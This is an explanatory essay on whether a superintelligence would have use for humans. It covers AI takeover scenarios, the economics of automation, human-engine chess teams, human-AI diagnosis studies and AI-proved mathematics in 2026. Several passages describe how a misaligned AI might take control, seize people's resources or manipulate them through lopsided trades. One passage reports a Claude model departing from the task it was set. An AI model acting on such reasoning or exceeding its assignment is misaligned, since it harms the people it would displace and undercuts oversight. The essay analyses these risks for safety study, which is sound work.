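# Would a superintelligence have use for humans? What happens to people's usefulness as AI passes human ability

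## The question, and a scale for how much an AI needs people

Whether a superintelligence would have any use for humans is a question in both AI safety and the economics of automation. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at practically every task. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, quotes a version of this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Economists want to know what happens to jobs and wages when machines can do all the work that people do. Safety researchers worry about misaligned AI, which is AI whose goals conflict with what people want. They use "takeover" to mean AI systems gaining control of the world against people's will. One hope is that after a takeover, the AIs would still need some jobs done and would keep people around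 to do them.

The hopeful argument usually goes in small steps. An AI slightly more capable than people would probably still have many uses for them, since it would have few robot bodies and some people would still beat it at some things. If it became a little more capable, a few of those jobs would go and most would stay. The same reasoning is then repeated for each further increase, to see which jobs are left. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the subject for general readers, describes a gradual climb like this as one possible future. Computers are as smart as rats in 2020 and gain two points a year on a scale of intelligence. They reach the average human in 2070, Einstein in 2120 and an IQ of 340 in 2190. Between 2070 and 2120, some people are still smarter than the machines and can work with them as equals, but this doesn't settle what use the machines would have for people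 in 2190.

The argument has two premises. People are useful to an AI just above their own level, and if they are useful at one level of capability, they are still useful one small step higher. If both are true, people are useful at every level the steps can reach, but they may be of very little use. Suppose people's work is worth 100 to the AI at the start and each step halves it. The work is always worth something, so both premises are true. But after seven steps it is worth less than 1, and after twenty less than a ten-thousandth. If it costs 1 to feed a person, employing people becomes unprofitable at the seventh step, even though that step halves the value of their work just as every earlier step did.

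The pessimist could still be wrong, because a value can fall at every step and yet settle at 10, comfortably above the cost of food. To tell whether it will stay above the cost of keeping a person, we need to know how fast it falls, whether it has a floor, and what that cost is.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work if they get enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. A worker's wage then settles at or below the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, but stays above zero. If computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, average wages end up higher than before. But total income grows with the stock of computers while wages don't, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo writes that if half of humanity stopped working today the economy would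 collapse, whereas in the later world "we would not be missed." He puts a human brain at up to 10^18 operations a second and cites an estimate that all computers together could eventually reach 10^54. Eight billion brains would be less than one part in 10^26 of that.

So is human work useful in Restrepo's economy? Every hour of it saves some computing, so yes. Does the economy need it? Clearly not.

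### Four questions

Much of the confusion about this topic comes from treating four questions as one. Does the AI need people, in the sense that without them it would lose something it can't replace? Does it gain from employing them? Would it gain more by taking their resources? Does it value them for themselves, whether or not they are useful?

Kaj Sotala distinguished the first two in 2012, while collecting arguments for the survey he later published with Roman Yampolskiy. He had a category called "They Will Need Us", for claims that AI is no great risk because it will always need something that humans have, but it had few entries. One was Samuel Butler's 1863 argument that machines would need people to help them reproduce. Sotala asked the readers of an online forum for more. He said he already had enough citations for the economic argument that AIs would do better to trade with people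 than to destroy them, and wanted arguments that destroying humanity would mean losing something essentially irreplaceable.

The replies had little substance. One reader expected superintelligences to study their own origins to understand aliens they might one day meet. Another cited the novelist Vernor Vinge's remark that people are a kind of backup, because they would rebuild the machines if all of them went away. These are reasons to keep some humans, or perhaps good records of them, but they don't give eight billion people anything to do.

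The argument from trade does better on the second question. It rests on comparative advantage, which is the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else, even while being worse at every task. The opportunity cost of doing something is the value of the best alternative given up. But a gain from trade doesn't settle the third question. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that anyone who relies on it assumes the AIs lack the will or the opportunity to get rid of humans and replace them with a better trading partner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made a related point in a list of statements that he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny. For an AI bent on making paperclips, leaving people alive has an opportunity cost even if the AI hates no one, because their atoms could be made into paperclips. In his reply, Caplan agreed at least that AIs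 are not "automatically nice".

The fourth question is whether the AI would be nice to humans, and a yes can override the answers to the others. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that writers who hope for this outcome compare it to how societies treat old people who have stopped producing. The young could band together to kill them and take their savings, but mostly they don't. If the answer is no, Sotala and Yampolskiy think the AI's mere indifference to human survival could be enough to threaten it.

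Being needed also doesn't make people safe. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. People in that world would have jobs but might not have much else.

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends starting from what the AI wants, asking how it could get more of that efficiently, and seeing whether the answer involves people. Most optimists start from a world with people in it and then look for reasons an AI would want that. The recommended method leads to the page's main claim, that almost no problem has happy, healthy, free people as its most efficient solution. Even if a superintelligence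 benefited from a diversity of viewpoints, it could design AI minds that were more varied than humans and took fewer resources to run. This is a strong argument that a superintelligence wouldn't need people, but a weaker one that people would have no jobs, because a worker can be worth employing without being the best solution. In Restrepo's model, people are worth paying simply because the better solution is in use elsewhere.

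### Adequacy, parity, supremacy

Later in 2026, again in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed measuring how much a field of work needs people by how much output it would lose without them. In every major sector of the economy, that loss would always have been 100%. Farms today have combine harvesters and seed drills, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand still and people would starve, just as they would have in the year 1000.

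Adequacy is the point at which machines alone can produce at least some output in a field. Removing people would then reduce output by less than 100% for the first time, though the loss would still be catastrophic. Cotra doubts that anyone will notice this point, since nobody hands a field over to machines that can barely do the work. Parity is the point at which removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. People may still be better at many important parts of the work. Supremacy is the point at which removing the people would raise output. Cotra's example is chess, where a human teammate is "pure deadweight" and no longer worth the overhead or the cost of food.

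A made-up example makes the distances easier to see. Suppose a country inspects its bridges on a fixed yearly budget, using people and AI-run drones. The drones improve over time, while people working without drones, using ropes and torches, can always do 200 inspections a day.

| Stage | Inspections a day, together | Drones alone | Loss without people | Loss without drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
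| Before adequacy | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Adequacy | 1,500 | 30 | 98% | 87% |
| Parity | 4,000 | 240 | 94% | 95% |
| Well past parity | 8,000 | 6,400 | 20% | 97.5% |
| Supremacy | 20,000 | 21,000 | a gain of 5% | 99% |

In the bridge example, AI reaches parity while people are still almost indispensable. This follows from the definition, which compares two losses. The loss without drones is the joint output minus what people produce alone, and the loss without people is the joint output minus what drones produce alone. Since the joint output is the same in both, the first loss is bigger exactly when drones alone produce more than people alone, as they do here (240 against 200). AI can therefore be at parity even though output would fall 94% if the people left. Cotra had earlier defined the full automation of AI research as the point where the leading company could fire its whole technical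 staff and lose less than 25% of its speed, a threshold she calls arbitrary. She describes full automation as somewhat better than parity, but the two are far apart in the bridge example, and the definitions don't require them to be close.

The people in the bottom row still do useful work. Suppose they account for 400 of the 20,000 inspections. Their pay would run enough extra drones for 1,100 more, and the drones lose another 300 waiting for human signatures. Without the people, the field would lose 400 inspections and gain 1,400, a net gain of 1,000. The people remain useful to the end, in the sense the step-by-step argument requires, even though the field would get more inspections done without them.

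In the first three rows the two losses add up to far more than 100%. Cotra's explanation is that people and machines are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. In the extreme case output is people multiplied by machines. Set either to zero and everything goes, so each loss is 100% and they sum to 200%. Restrepo's economy moves away from that pattern. Once computers do all the work that growth depends on, output in the simplest version of his model is

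Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the stock of computing, H is human work measured by the computing it would take to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Now the losses are plain shares, H/(Q + H) and Q/(Q + H), and they sum to exactly 100%. They can fall short of it too. If only 1,000 bridges a day need inspecting and either side could do 900 alone, removing either one costs 10%.

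In Restrepo's formula, H is never negative, so removing people never raises output and supremacy can't happen. Supremacy requires people to have drawbacks that the formula leaves out, such as the food they need and the delays they cause.

Cotra expects AI research and AI production to set the pace for other fields. By production she means chips, the factories that make them, power plants and everything else that AI runs on. She thinks AI supremacy in production would make people worse than useless for any physical goal whose success an alien could check, from mining ore to launching rockets. That is well beyond self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that, with their machines and factories, could survive and multiply if every human died. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. The scale hardly applies to activities whose output an alien couldn't score, such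 as a concert that people attend because a person is playing.

### When an AI would keep a worker

The missing costs fit into a simple account of what an employer would do if it cared only for output. It keeps a worker as long as

V > U + R + O.

V is the value of the person's work. U is upkeep, meaning the food, land and energy that keep the person working, and the supervision they require. R is the risk the person poses, for example through sabotage or by helping to build a rival AI. O is the profit the AI forgoes by not putting the same resources to their best other use.

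For example, a bridge inspector's work might be worth 100. Upkeep is 55, including 15 for supervision, the risk is 5, and the same resources spent on drones would bring a profit of 30. These add up to 90, less than the work is worth, so the inspector stays. If drones improve and that profit rises to 50, the total becomes 110 and the inspector goes, despite working as well as before. Upkeep can also rise if machines and people compete for the same land and energy. Restrepo concedes that his optimistic result about wages fails when other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to expand their supply.

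What "goes" means depends on the third question. An AI that respects property can stop paying the inspector, who still owns a house and a garden. If the AI doesn't respect property, it can take those too, so the resources at stake are everything the inspector lives on. Even respect for property may not protect people much. Sotala and Yampolskiy worry that a much smarter AI could lead people through a series of voluntary trades that left them with almost nothing. If the AI valued the inspector for the inspector's own sake, the left side of the inequality would have another term, which the account deliberately sets to zero.

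As of December 2026, AI research is somewhere near the bottom of the scale. Cotra judged it very close to adequacy and would not have been shocked to learn that it had already passed that point. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. But when Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, had frontier models try to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one, the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain. Over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies said in a July letter, described by the think tank IFP, that those companies were close to automating AI research completely.

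## Chess and diagnosis: when the human partner stops helping

Cotra's example of supremacy is chess, where tournaments with published scores made the progress public. Until the 1990s, the best human players beat the best chess programs, known as engines. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov called it his luck, "perhaps my bad luck", to have been champion when computers overtook people. By the end of 2014, the engine Komodo 8 had a rating close to 3300, according to *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), while no human has ever reached 2900.

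On Cotra's scale, an AI that overtakes people has only reached parity. For years after chess engines did so, a person working with an engine could still get better results than an engine alone. That advantage later disappeared, and how it disappeared matters more than Deep Blue's win to whether a superintelligence would have uses for people.

### Two amateurs and three home computers

In freestyle chess, players may use any computer help. Eight big online freestyle tournaments ran from 2005 to 2008, and to almost everyone's surprise, two club-level players from New Hampshire won the first and its $10,000 prize. Steven Cramton, a soccer and snowboarding coach, was rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, was rated 1381. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a helper of his own.

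They described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three home computers, one of them borrowed from Cramton's father, and ran engines that anyone could buy, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they usually took up to three candidates, split the analysis between them and compared the best lines across engines. They had also studied how each engine tended to evaluate each type of position. In one game of the final, nearly every engine recommended a small pawn move at move 23, but they moved the queen. Four moves later Fritz 8 still rated their opponent's position slightly higher. By move 34 almost any engine would have evaluated their position as winning.

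Computing power alone did worse. Two versions of Hydra, a special-purpose chess machine with 16 or 32 processors, went out before the quarter-finals in a field of people with computers, as ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports. Yet later that month Hydra led Michael Adams, Britain's top grandmaster, by 2.5 to 0.5 halfway through a match, according to ChessBase (2005).

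Kasparov concluded from this that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone (quoted in the blog post *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*). One tournament is weak evidence for that, and the results of later ones were more mixed. A team driven by Hydra won the second event, in 2006. In 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first of 112 in the qualifier for the sixth event but sixth in the final (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). The programmer Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, both strong players, won that final.

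Even in those years, the teams' edge is hard to see in their moves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers alone from the same period. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the engine's preferred move, but they came slightly behind the computers on average error size.

### From a small edge to none

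A better measurement comes from a 2014 tournament in which the 30 players could choose before each round whether to play as a team with an engine or let the engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59 of their 96 games against lone engines.

That is a score of about 56%, or an edge of 40 rating points. *The New Chess World Champion* puts the gain from doubling a computer's speed at about 30 points, so the human partner was worth somewhat more than one doubling. This probably overstates the human's contribution. The teams had the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. Against one private engine on very powerful hardware, the teams only broke even, with four wins each and 22 draws.

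By 2017, teams of a human and an engine had more or less lost their advantage over engines alone. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, by Ozymandias, a participant in that year's $20,000 tournament, gives performance ratings after 20 rounds. Excluding an entrant who had played only one game, two engines led with 2600 and 2594, followed by three teams with 2589, 2588 and 2587. The ratings are Ozymandias's own calculation, and they favour the human partners because he corrected for obvious blunders, most of which were mouse slips. In *$20,000 ICUC*, on the same event, he thought that a team still played better than an engine, but by so little that the choice had become "more a question of style than one of strength".

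Most games in recent world championship finals of correspondence chess have been draws. Players may use engines and have days for each move, and a final takes about two years or more. In the final that ended in 2022, 119 of 136 games were draws, and one unlucky player lost 13 of the other 17, according to the forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins, and ten people now share the title. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one player, the former world champion A.S. Dronov (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). A year later, 54% of the games in the following final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

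### What the person used to add

The human partner's first contribution was choosing between engines. Programs of the 2000s had different strengths, and someone who knew them well could guess which to trust when they recommended different moves. This didn't take much skill at chess. Anson Williams, who won the 2014 tournament, had no chess rating when he scored 23 wins and one loss in 51 freestyle games, according to The Chess Drum's *Anson Williams… King of Freestyle Chess*.

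For a while, engines became so strong that the choice of engine hardly mattered. The choice matters again now that strong engines work on different principles, but a program makes it instead of a person, as Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) points out. The researcher Tom Zahavy and his colleagues combined up to ten versions of the chess AI AlphaZero, each trained towards a different strategy. When one approach got stuck, the program switched to another, and the combination beat AlphaZero alone.

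The second contribution was seeing further than the engine could calculate. Jon Edwards, who won the correspondence title in 2022, gives an example in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one position, a book recommended castling, and engines of the time also favored it because it left White a pawn ahead. But the extra pawn was worthless because Black could set up a blockade that White would never break. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. The win was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate, but a hard-working human could find it.

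Edwards thinks that neural-network engines, which learn to judge positions from experience instead of relying on brute-force search, ended most of this. He saw very slow manoeuvring in blocked positions as the main hope left for people. He tried it in his world final, and spent dozens of moves getting his opponent to push one pawn a single square. Forcing the next push would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50, so the game ended in a draw.

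People also researched openings, and computer calculation caught up there too. Thomas Zipproth, who uses computers to build a library of opening moves, wrote in the same 2017 discussion that more calculation now solved every problem position he met, except for very closed positions and a few types of endgame.

While these contributions shrank, the problems of having a person involved remained. Nickel's list for 2014 includes time lost in operating the engines, mistakes in operating them, and misreading what they show. One game from that tournament illustrates these problems. A player had a queen check that would have won, but several engines rated it as equal. He thought for three and a half minutes, trusted them and drew. His opponent, meanwhile, was watching the engine Komodo analyse the same check and could see how strong it was. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the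 win, while Houdini took 80 minutes to show even a faint preference for the check. An engine could have given the player the right answer, but he had no way of knowing which engine to believe.

### Worse than the engine, or just no better?

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that a human and an AI playing chess as a team now play better than a human alone but worse than an AI alone. Cotra grants that such a team can still draw against an engine, as long as the person defers to the team's AI on every move.

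Whether a human partner makes the engine's results worse or merely no better seems to depend on the speed of the game. Someone who always defers plays the engine's moves, except when something goes wrong in passing them on. In fast games that is a real handicap, so "worse" looks right. Zipproth warned that with so many draws, mouse slips and lost connections would come to dominate the results. With days for each move, people can check what they have entered, and nearly every game ends in a draw, so the record supports only "no better". Even that evidence is indirect, because correspondence finals have no unaided engines to compare with. And if good play on both sides always leads to a draw, a slightly weaker team will draw as well, so the results would not show the difference.

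The difference hardly matters to an employer. In the account of when an AI would keep a worker, V is zero for a person who always defers and slightly negative for one who sometimes errs, so neither is worth any upkeep.

### Diagnosis, and knowing when to overrule

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim about medicine, that doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone. They give no figures, but researchers have run many experiments on human-AI teams in general.

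*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code, and some participants were doctors. The paper compares performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

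On average, teams of people and AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but somewhat worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). A patient therefore has good reason to prefer a doctor with AI to a doctor working alone, but less reason to want a doctor involved if the AI alone is an option.

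In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust themselves. They point to an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

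If the participants and the AI made their mistakes on the hotel reviews independently, at least one of them was right about 88% of the time, so a participant who always knew which to believe would have scored about 88%. Always believing the AI would have scored 73%. The actual participants scored 69% because they overruled the AI too often when it was right.

A second problem gets worse as the AI improves. Suppose a doctor judges whether each of 400 scans shows a tumour, and gets 300 right. She works with a series of better and better AIs, whose mistakes are again independent of hers.

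| AI alone gets right | They disagree on | AI right | Doctor right | Best possible team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 180 | 60 | 120 | 360 |
| 300 | 150 | 75 | 75 | 375 |
| 360 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 390 |
| 396 | 102 | 99 | 3 | 399 |

A perfect referee could add at most 60 scans to the better partner's score in the first row and 75 in the second, where the two are equally good, then 30 and finally 3. In the last row the doctor still disagrees with the AI 102 times, and she is wrong in 99 of them. To improve on the AI's score, she would have to pick out her three good objections without acting on more than two of the bad ones. A weaker partner adds value only if someone can tell, case by case, when that partner is right, and this becomes harder and adds less as the stronger partner improves.

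Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, a typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 cases, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition. When people got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's answer, teams tended to do better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was stronger (g = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, teams clearly did worse than the stronger of the two (g = −0.31). No study deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference.

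This is a fair objection to treating −0.54 as a universal rule. But Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with case-by-case data, where people learned to go along with the better-performing AI when they had informative signals. That would bring a team up to the AI's level, but it wouldn't make the person useful to the AI.

The meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant in diagnosis, so there is no sign that professionals are an exception to the pattern. The experiments predate the models of 2026, so they can't show how often those models beat doctors. But they do suggest that when an AI is better at diagnosis than a doctor, giving the doctor the final say will probably make the diagnoses less accurate than the AI's own, unless she has learned when to overrule it.

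Dividing the work differently might help. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their teams came out slightly ahead (g = 0.22), but with so few results the difference could be chance. Teams also did better on tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, than on tasks in which they chose between options, as they usually do in diagnosis.

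### What chess leaves out

Chess may be a poor guide to other work. In 2018 the writer Gwern Branwen said that the era of useful human-computer chess teams had lasted "barely a decade", and that it was irresponsible to have presented them as the future of work. A reader commenting on *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the post that quotes him, objected that one can't generalise from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Gwern replied that the optimists had generalised from the same games when the results supported their view. That is a fair criticism of the optimists, but it doesn't answer the reader's objection.

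The difference between chess and diagnosis that probably matters most for doctors is full information. Both chess players see the whole board, whereas a doctor in the room may notice a limp or a lie that never reaches the AI. In those cases she has good reason to overrule it, even if she reasons far less well. Her advantage lasts until someone gives the AI the same information. Chess also has an undisputed result, while doctors may disagree about what counts as a good outcome for a patient.

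People still play chess. Part of what they want from the game is that a human plays it, and they have changed its formats to keep it interesting. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* describes how Magnus Carlsen, still the top-rated player, gave up defending his world title and turned to faster games, where people make more mistakes, and to a version of chess with shuffled starting positions. FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, says hundreds of players are due in Istanbul at the end of December 2026 for the world championships in fast chess, which have a financial company as general sponsor. Even correspondence chess is attracting people. Tani counted 221 players in the 2026 preliminaries for its world championship, up from 180 the year before.

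## Mathematics in 2026: AI proves, people choose, check and explain

People and AI still share the work in mathematics, unlike in chess, where human partners stopped helping years ago. But AI's share grew enormously in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The most famous problem resolved was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

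djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This doesn't support the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which a machine could find by searching.

### What people did in five results

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points of a network. The textbook methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers and n³ steps for a network of n points. After decades of failing to lower those exponents, researchers adopted the hypothesis that nobody could, and used it to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis, with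 exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, so the result matters much more to theory than to practice.

An Anthropic employee was using an internal Claude model to investigate open problems in cryptography, and had told it to verify and improve some constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead developed this algorithm, in a session of 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. They simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm, extended it to answer queries that arrive one at a time, and replaced one of its steps with reductions that people had already published. A reduction turns one problem into another. People had spent decades linking problems in this way, so the new algorithm sped up a long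 list of them.

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, gave a method for finding one that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They say they verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

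Whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but this rule fails in some larger number systems. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of how it fails. In December, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had proved one case of the prediction, that a certain average is exactly 2. The agents generated the arguments under the guidance of one mathematician, Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody outside the company could check the proof, because DeepMind had not yet published the code for checking it by computer.

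On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. One manuscript proves the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a nearly best answer is too hard to compute. Mathematicians outside the company then had to check and understand the proofs. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton expected it to take months to check and digest the results he cared about.

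Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the problem was to show that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. When OpenAI announced a proof in October, it recruited outside experts as "shepherds" to understand the proof, verify it, explain it to others, check what earlier work it drew on and decide how to release it, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026). The committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross, accepted the proof in its November 25 report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). It also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on, and that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak.

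### What a computer can check

That last finding may seem odd, because a computer had already checked the proof. Many of these proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes definitions, a theorem and a proof, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Aaronson thinks this certifies a proof far more rigorously than a journal would normally demand.

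But the program can't check whether the definitions are the ones people had in mind. Suppose someone announces a proof of the famous conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but has mistakenly defined "prime" to mean "odd". The theorem is then trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would be right to accept the proof, because the theorem follows from that definition. A person (or another AI) has to notice that the definition is wrong.

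This was the Yang–Mills committee's main task. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They later wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. A company can also announce more on a press call than its paper proves. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI's published result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was narrower than its announcement, and that the company said it wouldn't claim the million-dollar prize.

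Computers are taking over most of the checking, leaving people to check the statement. This is a much smaller job, because a statement and its definitions may take a few pages when the proof takes hundreds. How much of the checking computers now do depends on how many proofs come in Lean. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of OpenAI's October results four days after the release. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, put the share of papers with checkable code at about 45% in November.

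AI is also translating older human proofs into Lean. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), reports doing the same in 24 days for the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the agents found mostly minor errors in it that human readers had missed or not corrected.

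### The jobs that are harder to hand over

People posed nearly all the problems that AI has solved. Aaronson and a colleague posed one as a conjecture in 2009, and *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that AI has now proved it. Choosing which problem to work on next is easier to automate than posing one. For *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (ProofAtlas, 2026), language models compared problems two at a time to rank them by importance. Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems for anyone's AI agent to attempt, and uses a proof checker to verify the attempts. In the 3SUM case, Claude departed from the problem a person had set and solved a more important one, but 3SUM was important because people had spent decades building a theory on it. Nicholas Williams, also writing in Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians have to work out what the good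 conjectures are in the first place. These results offer little evidence on how well AI can identify good conjectures.

Human guidance is becoming optional. No one supplied a strategy for 3SUM, although VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) claims that people still supply the initial strategies, which may be true of some results. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) reports that, a week before the Cohen–Lenstra papers, Google posted six others that its agents had written from the problem statements alone, with no mathematician involved. One of them gives a fast method for finding strategies in two-player games that are within 1/5 of an equilibrium, where earlier methods had stayed above 1/3.

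People still do most of the simplifying and explaining, though AI already does some of it. OpenAI's manuscripts show why this work is needed. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards the unique games conjecture for much of her career, told her husband, Aaronson, that its proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics. She found it impossible to read without AI help, so she asked Astra to state two of the key claims, which it pieced together from across the paper. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude to help with their writing and figures, and *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding routes through networks, acknowledges two AI models for help with the writing.

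Crediting earlier work has changed least. Moshkovitz found the citations in the unique games manuscript often irrelevant and confusing, and the Yang–Mills committee also complained about credit. Sometimes the person best able to trace an idea is the one who had it. Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

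### Past parity, probably short of supremacy

On Cotra's scale, mathematics is past adequacy, since AI has proved new theorems with no mathematician involved. It also probably reached parity during 2026, at least for solving problems that someone has already stated. The case for parity rests on djbinder's count and measures output by the number of well-known problems resolved. Without AI, people working at their record pace of four a year would have resolved two in six months, about 30 fewer than the actual 32. Without people, the loss would have been smaller than that if AI alone could have resolved at least three, which seems very likely given what Claude and Google's agents did unaided.

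This measure favors AI because it counts problems with a clear statement and a definite answer. If people stopped posing problems, AI could work on the existing ones for a while, but at the current rate it would soon run out of famous ones. Whether mathematics would then stay past parity depends on whether AI can pose good questions itself.

Supremacy would mean that AI proved more theorems without mathematicians' help than with it. There is reason to expect this later in mathematics than in diagnosis, because human mistakes are easier to catch. When a doctor wrongly overrules a better AI, nobody can tell in time. A mathematician's bad idea may waste computing time, but a proof checker will stop it from producing a false theorem. A mathematician who is wrong 49 times out of 50 can still be useful if the fiftieth idea leads to a proof that the AI would have missed.

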